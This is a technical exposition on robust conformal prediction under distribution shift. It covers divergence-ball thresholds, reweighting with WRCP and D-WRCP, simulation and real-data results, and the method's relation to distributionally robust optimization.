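The weights recover much of the lost coverage, but coverage is still too high under mild corruption and too low under the most severe corruption. Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift first, because the weights can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift.

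Unlabelled data, however plentiful, cannot make this a guarantee against arbitrary shifts. The same target images could come from a distribution in which every image's true label is the one with the highest score. A threshold that covers 90% of cases under that distribution must admit every label for 90% of the images.

Han and colleagues prove a related result for coverage within each class. They construct two target distributions with the same inputs and the same labelled source data. In the first, a class occurs only where its scores are low, while in the second it also occurs where they are high, so the class needs a higher threshold there. A method without target labels cannot tell the two distributions apart, so if it achieves coverage under both, its prediction sets are larger than necessary for the first.

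The result does not apply if the user can assume a link between source and target, such as pure covariate shift. Ai and Ren estimate the input shift from unlabelled data and use a divergence ball only for the conditional shift.

### Radii from known sources of error

Engineers can sometimes state the possible errors in physical units. These errors are easiest to convert into a Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood, as in the image experiments of Aolaritei and colleagues. For a temperature forecast with the absolute residual as score, an error of $u$ degrees in the measured temperature changes the score by at most $u$, so ε can be set to $u$ without estimating a Lipschitz constant. An error in an input sensor is harder to convert, because its effect depends on how much the model's forecast changes with that input.

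When several errors can occur together, their limits add. If the thermometer is off by up to 0.2 degrees and rounding adds up to 0.05, ε is 0.25. If 1% of readings fail and a clerk mislabels another 2%, ρ is at most 0.03. The coverage guarantee is then the full $1-\alpha$, as long as the stated limits are true.

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the user must choose a cutoff and count larger errors toward ρ. Suppose forecast residuals have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees and a new thermometer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. With α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is 2.47 degrees. If the cutoff is 0.2 degrees, 4.6% of the noise exceeds it and the threshold rises to 3.08 degrees, while a cutoff of 0.3 degrees is exceeded by 0.3% of the noise and gives a threshold of 2.79 degrees. The user should choose the cutoff before seeing the calibration scores so that the ranking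 argument remains valid.

Both thresholds are far too cautious if the noise is independent of the forecast error. The standard deviation of the sum is then 1.503 degrees, and raising the threshold by less than 0.01 degrees restores 90% coverage. The neighborhood also allows noise that always makes the error larger, which is plausible for a biased instrument but not for random electronic noise.

Knowledge of a population's makeup fits a chi-square ball better. If a hospital expects a patient group to grow from 20% to at most 35% of its cases, and nothing else to change, the divergence is at most $0.15^2/(0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.14$. The corresponding level at α = 0.1 is 0.967.

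### When nothing is known about the shift

Without any of this information, a user can still report how the prediction sets grow with the radius, which requires no target labels. Computing the entire curve requires sorting the calibration scores only once. With 1,000 scores and α = 0.1, the curve has 100 finite steps, from the 901st smallest score to the largest. For a Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhood, the curve becomes a surface over ε and ρ, like the one Aolaritei and colleagues plotted for the wildlife photographs.

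The curve is most informative when a decision depends on the set. Suppose a model forecasts 6 degrees, and a road crew will spread salt unless the interval excludes freezing. The crew can stay at home as long as the threshold is below 6 degrees. If 990 of 1,000 calibration residuals are smaller than that, the raised rank may go up to 990, which corresponds to a level of 990/1001 = 0.989. The largest radius at which the decision still stands is the Bernoulli divergence between 0.9 and 0.989:

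| Divergence | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.73 |
| KL | 0.136 |
| Total variation | 0.089 |

All three numbers describe the same threshold, but the ratio $0.1/0.011$ is more intuitive. It means that the decision stands unless errors of 6 degrees or more become about nine times as common as in calibration. A meteorologist can judge whether that is plausible without choosing a divergence. For a classifier, the same calculation gives the radius at which a second diagnosis enters the prediction set.

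The calculation finds the radius from the calibration scores, so it must allow for sampling error. If 10 residuals in a sample of 1,000 are 6 degrees or more, the true share could be as high as 1.7%, at 95% confidence. At a share of 1.7%, the largest chi-square radius drops from 0.73 to about 0.42, and the ratio drops from nine to six.

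## Reweighting the inputs and bounding only the remaining shift

A divergence ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels must be large enough to cover the shift in the inputs, even though we can estimate that shift from unlabelled test inputs. Ai and Ren's weighted robust conformal prediction (WRCP) instead corrects this covariate shift with weights and applies the worst case only to the shift in the distribution of labels given inputs.

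### The weighted threshold

Let $w(x) = dQ_X/dP_X$ be the likelihood ratio of the inputs. WRCP sets no limit on its size. The ratio only has to exist, which means that every kind of input in the test data must also occur under the calibration distribution. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the same condition for weighted conformal prediction without a ball. For the answers, WRCP assumes that

$$D_f\big(Q_{Y|X=x}\,\|\,P_{Y|X=x}\big) \le \rho \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

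For a new input $x$, calibration point $i$ gets the weight $p_i(x)$, and the remaining weight $p_{n+1}(x)$ goes to a score of infinity:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The threshold is the quantile of these weighted scores at the raised level:

$$\hat q(x) = \text{Quantile}\Big(g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha);\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)\,\delta_{S_i} + p_{n+1}(x)\,\delta_\infty\Big),$$

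where $\delta_s$ is a unit of probability at the score $s$. In practice, the user sorts the calibration scores and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest score, until the sum reaches the level. The mass at infinity takes the place of the test point's unknown score, as the "+1" does in plain conformal prediction.

At ρ = 0 the level is $1-\alpha$, and WRCP becomes ordinary weighted conformal prediction. If the weights are constant, every score has weight $1/(n+1)$, and the threshold equals the one for the joint ball.

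In the two-group example, suppose the hard group grows from 20% to 50% of cases, and the distribution of answers within each group also shifts by a chi-square divergence of 0.1. If the residuals are Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and 1.89 in the two groups, the plain threshold is 1.96. Reweighting alone raises it to 2.49, and WRCP with ρ = 0.1 raises it to 3.34. A joint ball needs a radius of 0.72 to contain both shifts, because their values of $1+\chi^2$ multiply to give 1.5625 × 1.1 ≈ 1.72. This radius gives a threshold of 3.64. WRCP's intervals are only 8% narrower here, but the difference grows when many inputs shift.

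WRCP can return the trivial set for some inputs and finite sets for others because $p_{n+1}(x)$ depends on $x$. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training data but 1% of the test population. Its members have a weight of about 21, and everyone else has a weight of 0.99. With 1,000 calibration points, a test case from the subgroup puts about 2% of the total weight at infinity. A chi-square radius of 0.5 requires a level of 0.985, which allows at most 1.5% at infinity, so every member of the subgroup gets the trivial set, while the others usually get finite ones.

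### Why coverage holds

The proof fixes the calibration data and a test input $x$, which together determine the prediction set, and compares two coverage probabilities. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the set contains an answer drawn from $P_{Y|X=x}$, and $b(x)$ the same probability for an answer drawn from $Q_{Y|X=x}$. The set either contains the answer or doesn't, so the data processing inequality gives $b(x) \ge g_\rho(a(x))$.

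Averaging $b(x)$ over test inputs and calibration sets gives the coverage the user wants. Since $g_\rho$ is convex, this average is at least $g_\rho$ of the average of $a(x)$, by Jensen's inequality. The average of $a(x)$ is the coverage under a pure covariate shift, with inputs from $Q$ and answers from $P$. By the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues, the weighted quantile covers at least $g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ under this shift. Applying $g_\rho$ to this level returns $1-\alpha$, provided $g_\rho(1) \ge 1-\alpha$.

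### Weights from a classifier

Users rarely know $w$, but they can estimate it with a classifier that distinguishes training inputs from test inputs. If the classifier gives an input $x$ a probability $\hat\pi(x)$ of coming from the test data, then $\hat\pi(x)/(1-\hat\pi(x))$ estimates $w(x)$ up to a constant factor, which cancels in the formula for the weights. Ai and Ren train the classifier on half of the test inputs and on the training data that they do not use for calibration. They build prediction sets for the other half of the test inputs, then swap the halves and repeat. If there are few test inputs, users can instead retrain the classifier for each one, using all the others.

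The estimated weights correspond to an input distribution $\tilde Q_X$ that differs from the true $Q_X$. WRCP has its full guarantee for inputs from $\tilde Q_X$. Coverage under the true inputs, before any conditional shift, can be lower by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. The slope of $g_\rho$ magnifies that loss, so the guarantee becomes

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\, g_\rho'\big(g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)\; \mathbb{E}_P\left| \frac{\hat w(X)}{\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w(X)]} - w(X) \right|.$$

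For α = 0.1 and a chi-square radius of 0.1, the slope is 1.75. Weights that misplace 2% of the test inputs can therefore reduce coverage by 3.5 percentage points. Raising the level by 0.02 would restore the guarantee, but users rarely know an upper bound on the error in the weights.

Underestimating the radius lowers the coverage guarantee further. Ai and Ren prove a version of the bound for a radius $\hat\rho$ estimated from data independent of the training and test data. Coverage is then at least $g_{\rho^*}(g_{\hat\rho}^{-1}(1-\alpha))$, minus the weight error times the slope of $g_{\rho^*}$ at the chosen level. For example, with an assumed chi-square radius of 0.01 and a true one of 0.05, a total variation error of 0.02 in the weights lowers the guarantee from 86.8% to 84.1%.

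Two recent papers address weight error. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) starts from a range of possible weights instead of a single estimate. It computes a predictive distribution for every weight vector in that range and keeps the outer envelope. The result is less precise but has a finite-sample guarantee if the range is reliable. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) derive a posterior distribution for the risk of every threshold. This posterior is exact only when the weights are correct, so they also bound the actual risk in terms of the weight error and the conditional shift.

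Even exact weights make the threshold noisier. In the rare-subgroup example, there is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 calibration points belongs to the subgroup. If one does, it carries about 2% of the weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* raises the level further to guarantee coverage for most calibration sets, not just on average.

Another remedy is to cap large weights, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) does. A cap $B$ reduces the influence of any single point, but the capped weights no longer represent the whole test population. The missing share is $\mathbb{E}_P[\max(w(X)-B,0)]$, which also bounds the total variation error that the cap introduces. The cap has to be fairly low to improve the theoretical guarantee, because the number of calibration points required by the paper's error bound grows with $B^2$.

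Sometimes the user knows only the direction of the input shift, for example that older patients will become more common. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) keeps a ball for the shift but requires the likelihood ratio to increase in the known direction. For small shifts and a fixed allowance ε for extra risk, the largest tolerable radius is then about

$$\rho \approx \frac{f''(1)\,\varepsilon^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}[\pi(R)(X)]},$$

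where $\pi(R)$ is the best monotone approximation to the risk as a function of the input. Suppose the miss rate has a variance of 0.01 across patients, but its monotone trend with age has a variance of only 0.0025. An allowance of one percentage point then permits a chi-square radius of 0.04 instead of 0.01.

### A threshold that tolerates two imperfect estimates

With many inputs, the weights may be too inaccurate for WRCP. Ai and Ren's debiased version, D-WRCP, also trains a model $\hat m(x;t)$ of the probability that the score at input $x$ is at most $t$. It estimates coverage under the new inputs as

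$$\hat p(t) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(X_i)\big(\mathbf 1\{S_i \le t\} - \hat m(X_i;t)\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(X_i)} + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} \hat m(X'_j;t),$$

where $X'_1,\dots,X'_m$ are the other test inputs in the same half. The sum over test inputs is the model's own estimate of coverage, and the weighted sum corrects it using the calibration scores. If $\hat m$ is right, the correction averages to zero whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the correction removes the errors of $\hat m$. The threshold is the smallest $t$ from which $\hat p$ stays at or above $g_\rho^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. D-WRCP needs this rule because $\hat p$ can fall as $t$ rises.

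When both estimates are imperfect, the remaining error is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors. For example, errors of 0.2 in the normalized weights and 0.05 in $\hat m$ leave an error of at most 0.01. The estimate $\hat m$ only has to be accurate near the relevant quantile, whereas earlier doubly robust methods needed accuracy at every threshold. An earlier version of the paper measured the error in $\hat m$ against the yes/no outcome instead of its probability, so even a perfect $\hat m$ would have a nonzero error. The 2025 revision corrects this mistake.

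The theorem for D-WRCP subtracts the slope of $g_\rho$ times

$$2 \times \text{product error} + \sqrt{\frac{16\,w_{\max}^2}{n}+\frac{2}{m}},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest estimated weight relative to the average. With $n = m = 1000$ and $w_{\max} = 3$, the square root alone is 0.38. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than a million calibration points. The theorem explains why the method should work in large samples, but the evidence for ordinary sample sizes comes from experiments.

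### A simulation with 50 inputs

Ai and Ren simulated 50 independent Gaussian inputs, ten of which affect the answer, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. In the test data, one input's mean rises by η and another's falls by η, where η is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8. The conditional shift makes residuals beyond ±1.86 about 1.59 times as common and all others 0.96 times as common, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.01. Each of the 100 runs used 2,000 training points, half of them for calibration, and 2,000 test points. They fitted a linear model by lasso, estimated the weights with a random forest, and tried radii from 0.005 to 0.025.

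Plain and weighted conformal prediction fell short of the 90% coverage target. WRCP and D-WRCP had almost exactly 90% coverage at the true radius and stayed reasonably close to 90% at the other radii. The joint-ball method was overly conservative and often returned infinite intervals.

The conditional shift in this simulation is the worst distribution for a KL radius of 0.01. The raised level is 0.937, the share of standard Gaussian residuals between −1.86 and 1.86. With a perfect model, the plain interval would cover 86.4% of the test cases, and WRCP with exact weights would cover 90%. The near-exact coverage therefore confirms the theory when the threshold is tight, but most real shifts of this size would leave coverage above 90%.

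The joint ball fails because of its radius. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance, the KL divergence is half the squared length of the mean shift. The two shifted means give $(\eta^2+\eta^2)/2 = \eta^2$, and by the chain rule the joint ball needs a radius of $\eta^2 + 0.01$. The table gives the resulting levels and, for a perfect model, the interval half-widths. WRCP's level is 0.937 in every row, and its half-width would be 1.86.

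| η | Joint KL radius | Joint level | Joint half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.949 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.997 | 2.97 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.99994 | infinite with 1,000 points |

At η = 0.8, the radius exceeds 0.37, the limit for 1,000 calibration points, so the joint method would need about 17,000 points for a finite threshold. WRCP with exact weights would return the trivial set for fewer than one test input in a thousand, although its weighted quantile would be roughly as noisy as one computed from 278 equally weighted scores. Capping the weights at 20 would remove these trivial sets and miss 0.6% of the test distribution, which could lower coverage by at most 0.7 percentage points.

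But the comparison understates how well the joint ball can perform. The residuals here hardly depend on the inputs, so a radius of 0.01 would have covered the shift in the scores and worked about as well as WRCP, although the user could not have known this from unlabelled inputs.

Further simulations changed one element at a time. When only the answers shifted, the joint method remained too conservative because the random forest estimated a nonzero covariate divergence even though the inputs had not shifted. When only the inputs shifted, weighted conformal prediction reached its target coverage and WRCP was slightly too conservative. A nonlinear model led to the same ranking of methods.

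The choice of divergence only mildly affected coverage. At a radius of 0.01, a perfect model would cover 90% of the simulated test cases with KL, 88.9% with chi-square and 87.4% with total variation. The chi-square and total variation sets fall short because the shift is larger than the radius on those scales, at 0.023 and 0.037 respectively.

### Students, incomes and headlines

Each real-data experiment had a target coverage of 80% and used 100 random splits. The table describes the data, and its last column gives the largest KL radius for which the joint method has a finite threshold.

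| Study | Source data | Test data | Calibration points per split | Largest joint radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning mindsets | 3,384 students with the intervention | 7,007 students without it | 1,692 | 0.99 |
| ACS income | 103,021 people in New York | 4,899 people in South Dakota | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| COVID information | 811 participants in the original study | 1,583 participants in the replication | about 405 | 0.70 |

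The mindsets study measured how an intervention that encourages a growth mindset affects students. The task was to predict how students who had not received it would have done if they had. Nobody can observe that outcome, so the researchers generated outcomes from a model fitted to the real data. They then hid two of the ten student characteristics, both of which affected the outcomes, to create a conditional shift.

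For the income data, the task was to predict from nine characteristics whether a person earns at least $50,000. Each split used 2,000 people from each state. The COVID studies tested whether a reminder to think about accuracy makes people less willing to share false headlines, and the task was to predict a participant's willingness to share.

Plain and weighted conformal prediction fell short of the 80% coverage target in all three studies. Weighting raised coverage somewhat for incomes and headlines, which suggests that the input shift explained only part of the loss. The prediction sets based on the joint ball were overly conservative in all three studies and covered far more than 80% of the students. WRCP and D-WRCP covered close to 80% over a wide range of radii, with much smaller sets.

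The radii went up to 0.04. At an 80% target, increasing ρ from 0.005 to 0.04 raises the level only from 0.84 to 0.90, so stable coverage over this range is less surprising. In a fourth experiment, with satellite images and an index of household wealth, Ai and Ren used radii from 0.10 to 0.18. WRCP again reached the target with informative intervals, but the paper gives users without labels no way to tell that this task needed larger radii than the others.

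### Average and pointwise bounds

An f-divergence limits the conditional shift on average over the possible answers. A stricter assumption limits it for every answer:

$$\frac1\Gamma \;\le\; \frac{dQ_{Y|X}}{dP_{Y|X}} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

A level of $1-\alpha/\Gamma$ is then enough, as with any known bound on the likelihood ratio. At α = 0.1, Γ = 2.57 gives the same level as a chi-square radius of 0.1.

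The pointwise bound requires a higher level than the chi-square bound when a few rare answers become much more common. For example, if answers with a total probability of 0.1% become ten times as common, the pointwise bound requires Γ = 10 and a level of 0.99. The chi-square divergence is only 0.081, so a level of 0.957 is enough.

At high coverage targets, however, the pointwise bound can be less demanding. With a 99% target, a chi-square radius of 0.1 allows misses to become 12 times as common, whereas a pointwise bound of Γ = 2.57 still limits the increase to a factor of 2.57. The pointwise bound is then the better choice for a user who can justify a maximum factor.

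The pointwise bound comes from the study of hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor affects both who receives a treatment and how they fare. If doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look robust, and that impression isn't recorded, outcomes among treated patients give a biased estimate of how the others would have done with the drug, even after weighting by the recorded characteristics. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) and *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) build conformal intervals under a pointwise bound on this bias.

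Critics of that limit argue that a single extreme case can determine Γ. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) therefore restricts an expectation instead, and *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) uses an f-divergence. WRCP applies directly to the f-divergence version, with weights that depend on each patient's estimated probability of treatment.

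### One radius for every input

WRCP still assumes that the same ρ holds at almost every input, so critics' objection to Γ also applies to ρ. If the conditional chi-square divergence is 5 for 1% of test inputs and 0.05 for the rest, the assumption requires ρ = 5 and a level of 0.998.

The guarantee does not actually need this. Ai and Ren's supporting lemma states that $g_\rho(\beta)$ is convex in ρ and β together, although their proof uses convexity only in β. If the divergence at input $x$ is $\rho(x)$, Jensen's inequality applied to both arguments gives

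$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[g_{\rho(X)}(a(X))\big] \;\ge\; g_{\bar\rho}\big(\mathbb{E}_{Q}[a(X)]\big), \qquad \bar\rho = \mathbb{E}_{Q_X}[\rho(X)].$$

The radius therefore only has to cover the average divergence over the test inputs. In the example, this average is 0.0995, and the level drops from 0.998 to 0.961.

WRCP moves the center of the joint ball from $P$ to the distribution with inputs from $Q_X$ and answers from $P_{Y|X}$. The f-divergence of $Q$ from this new center equals $\bar\rho$. For KL, $\bar\rho$ is the conditional term in the chain rule, so WRCP removes only the covariate term from the radius.

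Coverage at the worst inputs can be far below the average. If the sets cover 96.1% of answers at every input before the shift, coverage could fall to 53% for the 1% of cases with a divergence of 5. A user who knows which group is at risk can calibrate it separately with a larger radius.

Unlabelled inputs might also help to set the radius. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) argues that the strength of the observed covariate shift can bound that of the unknown conditional shift. It uses this relationship to generalize effect estimates from one population to another, and its intervals improve on both reweighting alone and worst-case bounds. A user of WRCP could similarly choose a larger ρ when the inputs have shifted more. But the two shifts need not grow together. In Ai and Ren's simulation, the covariate divergence increased from 0.01 to 0.64 while the conditional divergence stayed at 0.01. A rule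 that tied ρ to the inputs would therefore need support from past shifts in the same application.

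## How the method relates to distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) uses the same neighborhoods to train models and make decisions. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss under $P$, while DRO minimizes the highest average loss under any distribution in the neighborhood. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this problem for f-divergence balls. For model parameters θ and a data point $Z = (X, Y)$, they solve

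$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)].$$

In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the inner problem finds the worst distribution for a given model, and the outer problem adjusts the model. Robust conformal prediction has the same inner problem, with a loss of 1 when the prediction set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is the miss rate, so its worst case is $1-g(\beta)$ for a threshold with coverage β under $P$. The outer problem is much simpler than in DRO because the model is fixed and the user only has to find the smallest threshold whose worst-case miss rate is at most α.

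### Why a 0–1 loss makes the problem easy

The usual way to solve the inner problem is through its dual, which replaces the search over distributions with a minimization over two numbers:

$$\sup_{D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\rho+\eta\Big\}.$$

Here $f^*(s)=\sup_t\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. The multiplier λ penalizes divergence, and η ensures that the probabilities under $Q$ add up to 1. If the loss is convex in θ, an optimizer can minimize over θ, λ and η together.

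For the chi-square divergence with $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, minimizing over λ leaves

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

Duchi and Namkoong have $1+2\rho$ because they use $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$. Only losses above $\eta$ contribute, so protecting against shift means controlling the upper tail of the losses.

With a 0–1 loss, the expectation depends on $P$ only through the miss rate $m$. Minimizing over η then gives $m+\sqrt{\rho\,m(1-m)}$ until this reaches 1, which matches the earlier formula for $g$. The user can therefore find the largest permissible $m$ with a closed formula or a search over a single number. With a general loss, the worst case depends on the whole distribution of losses, and the user must re-solve the dual for every threshold or model.

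### Losses with more than two values

Coverage treats all misses alike. If a photograph shows several objects, a user may instead want to limit the average fraction of true labels that the prediction set omits. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction to such losses, provided they never increase as the set grows. The method chooses the smallest threshold at which the average calibration loss, corrected for sample size, is at most α.

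Suppose every photograph has two true labels, and at some threshold the prediction set contains both for 85% of photographs, only one for 10%, and neither for 5%. The loss, which is the fraction of true labels omitted, has an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.255. For a chi-square radius of 0.1, the dual gives a worst-case average of $0.10+\sqrt{0.1}\times0.255=0.181$. A loss that takes only the values 0 and 1 and has the same average would have a worst case of 0.195, because it has the largest variance of any loss between 0 and 1 with that average.

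The 0–1 formula is a safe bound for every loss between 0 and 1, and for every f-divergence. If we toss a coin for each case that lands heads with probability equal to the loss, the average loss is the overall probability of heads. By the data processing inequality, a shift of size ρ in the data distribution shifts the coin's distribution by at most ρ, so the 0–1 formula applies to the coin and therefore bounds the average loss.

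A user can therefore run conformal risk control with the target $1-g^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ instead of α. For α = 0.1 and a chi-square radius of 0.1, this target is 0.039. The expected loss then stays at or below α under every distribution in the neighborhood. The proof uses Jensen's inequality as the coverage proof does.

The closest published result is probably in *C-RAG* (2024), which concerns language models that retrieve documents before answering. It gives an upper bound on any bounded risk for all test distributions within a stated Hellinger distance, another f-divergence. More recent papers, such as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) and *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), handle distribution shift by reweighting the calibration data, which requires the likelihood ratio.

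*Conformal Risk Control* also shows that, under an arbitrary shift, its ordinary threshold has expected loss at most $\alpha$ plus $B$ times the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration point and the test point, where the loss is at most $B$. With 1,000 calibration points and a total variation shift of 0.001, that sum is 1, so the bound is useless. If the test point is independent of the calibration data, fixing the calibration set first gives the much better bound $\alpha+B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

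### Training a model and validating one

DRO changes the model to improve its worst-case loss, whereas robust conformal prediction takes any model and measures how large its prediction sets have to be. The two can be combined, as long as the model is not trained on the calibration data.

One of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations shows what the combination can achieve. The outcome is a linear function of five Gaussian inputs plus a little noise, except that the first input's slope increases by 1 when that input is in its top 5%. With enough data, least squares adds 0.22 to that slope everywhere, which suits the common cases. The fully robust model adds 0.5, halfway between the true increases of 0 and 1.

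From this design one can calculate the half-widths of the conformal intervals at a 90% target:

| Model | Plain threshold | Chi-square radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.43 | 1.37 |
| Fully robust | 0.84 | 1.05 |

Robust training doubles the width of the plain intervals but makes the robust ones 23% narrower. At the raised level of 0.961, the intervals have to cover some of the rare cases, which least squares predicts badly. A user who intends to apply a robust threshold may therefore prefer a model with a worse average error.

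Duchi and Namkoong also interpret the neighborhoods in terms of subpopulations. If the likelihood ratio $dQ/dP$ can be at most $1/p$, the neighborhood contains exactly the distributions of subpopulations that make up at least a share $p$ of the data. The worst-case average loss is then the conditional value-at-risk, which is the mean of the largest share $p$ of losses. For any f-divergence ball, the worst-case loss is the largest value in a family of mixtures of these means, with different shares $p$. Training to minimize the worst-case loss therefore improves performance on hard subpopulations without having to identify them.

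Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that matching a radius to a subpopulation size is difficult in general, but it is easy for coverage. With a 90% target, a chi-square radius of 0.1 keeps coverage at or above the target in every subpopulation that makes up at least 39% of the population. With a 99% target, the same radius does this for every subpopulation of at least 8%.

Duchi and Namkoong suggest choosing the radius by a method similar to the subgroup searches described earlier. They sort the training data by answer, divide them into five groups, and choose the radius whose model has the lowest loss on the worst group's held-out data. If a small sample from a difficult subpopulation is available, they tune the radius on that instead. They call both methods heuristics and say the right choice of radius is an open question.

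### Sampling error and real shift

Much of the DRO literature assumes no distribution shift. The neighborhood surrounds the empirical distribution and allows for the difference between the sample and the population, so its radius shrinks as the sample grows. For f-divergences, the radius has the form $\rho/n$, and the worst-case average loss over the neighborhood is an upper confidence bound on the true average loss.

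For a 95% bound with the chi-square divergence, ρ is $1.645^2=2.71$, so the radius ρ/n is 0.0027 for 1,000 data points. This radius adds 1.6 percentage points to a miss rate of 10%, and the radius for 100,000 data points adds only 0.16. A radius of 0.1, chosen for real shift, adds 9.5 percentage points regardless of how much data the user has. A radius copied from a DRO paper about sampling error will therefore be far too small to protect against shift.

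An f-divergence ball around the empirical distribution contains only reweighted versions of the sample, so it never contains a continuous $P$. The resulting bound is valid because of a limit theorem for the average loss. A Wasserstein ball can contain $P$, but *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes that its guarantees then converge at a rate of $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for f-divergences. In ten dimensions, halving the radius of the Wasserstein ball takes about 1,000 times as much data.

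Robust conformal prediction handles sampling error by choosing a slightly higher rank, so the whole radius can be used for distribution shift. It also works with scalar scores, so the dimension $d$ is 1 even if the inputs are images.

### Raising the level or shifting the value

Long and colleagues compare conformal prediction with Wasserstein DRO as two ways to correct for sampling error. Both must give coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, the calibration-conditional guarantee. Conformal prediction raises the level of the quantile. Wasserstein DRO, with a $W_\infty$ ball around the empirical scores, leaves the level at $1-\alpha$ and adds the ball's radius to the quantile's value. The two corrections are

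$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{(level)},\qquad r=\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{(value)},$$

where γ is the Hoeffding correction and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest density of the scores anywhere in their range.

The factor $1/p_{\min}$ converts probabilities into score units. Where the scores have density $p$, raising the level by a small amount $\gamma$ moves the threshold by about $\gamma/p$. For conformal prediction, only the density near the threshold matters. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, show that the same local density appears in the marginal cost of reliability for decisions based on forecasts. The $W_\infty$ ball, however, has to contain $P$, so every quantile must be within $r$ of its true value, even where the density is lowest.

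With 1,000 scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, γ is 0.039 and $r$ is 0.043. If the density falls to 0.1 anywhere, even far from the threshold, $r$ rises to 0.43, nearly half the score range. For Gaussian or exponential scores, the density has no positive lower bound, so the formula gives no radius. Users also rarely know $p_{\min}$. In practice they tune the radius and lose the guarantee for $P$, although the threshold still covers every distribution in the chosen ball around the sample.

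#### Tails and small samples

Long and colleagues argue that a tuned radius can be better when the upper tail is long. The largest scores are then far apart, so moving up a few ranks can raise the threshold a lot. A fixed radius adds the same amount regardless of the spacing. In simulations with 1,000 scores, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding rule exceeded the true quantile by 21% for Gaussian scores and 22% for exponential ones. Wasserstein DRO with a tuned radius exceeded it by 10% and 8%.

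But most of this gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Under the exact binomial rule, the 916th score is enough, and it exceeds the true quantile by about 7% for both distributions. The simulations also didn't include a heavy-tailed distribution. Both distributions are light-tailed by the paper's definition, which requires the tail to decay at least exponentially.

Small samples are the other case where Long and colleagues recommend DRO. A conformal threshold is infinite until the sample reaches a minimum size, which depends on how the rule bounds the binomial probabilities. The table gives these sizes for δ = 0.05.

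| Error rate α | Hoeffding | Exact binomial | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 170 | 29 | 172 |
| 0.05 | 639 | 59 | 343 |
| 0.01 | 15,178 | 299 | 1,712 |

The Hoeffding minimum grows with $1/\alpha^2$, while the other two grow with $1/\alpha$. Bernstein's inequality accounts for the variance, but an extra term makes it slightly worse than Hoeffding's at α = 0.1.

The DRO threshold is finite even with one calibration score, but it may be too large to be useful. For uniform scores and a single calibration point, the certified radius is 1.36, which is more than the score range. At α = 0.1, the DRO threshold typically stays above the largest possible score until there are about 185 calibration points, whereas the exact conformal rule needs only 29.

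#### Images, exam questions and vehicles

Long and colleagues then compared the rules on real data without shift. They used ImageNet, the nuScenes vehicle forecasts and MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 71.7% of the MMLU questions correctly. For each task, they drew 1,000 calibration sets of 1,000 points each and set α = δ = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of calibration sets for which the prediction sets reached 90% coverage, with the average prediction set size in parentheses. This percentage should be at least 90%.

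| Threshold | ImageNet (labels) | MMLU (options) | nuScenes (radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conformal | 54.7% (1.8) | 55.7% (1.76) | 55.4% (24.0 m) |
| Exact binomial | 90.4% (2.0) | 89.1% (1.84) | 89.0% (24.8 m) |
| Hoeffding | 100% (2.7) | 100% (2.04) | 100% (26.8 m) |
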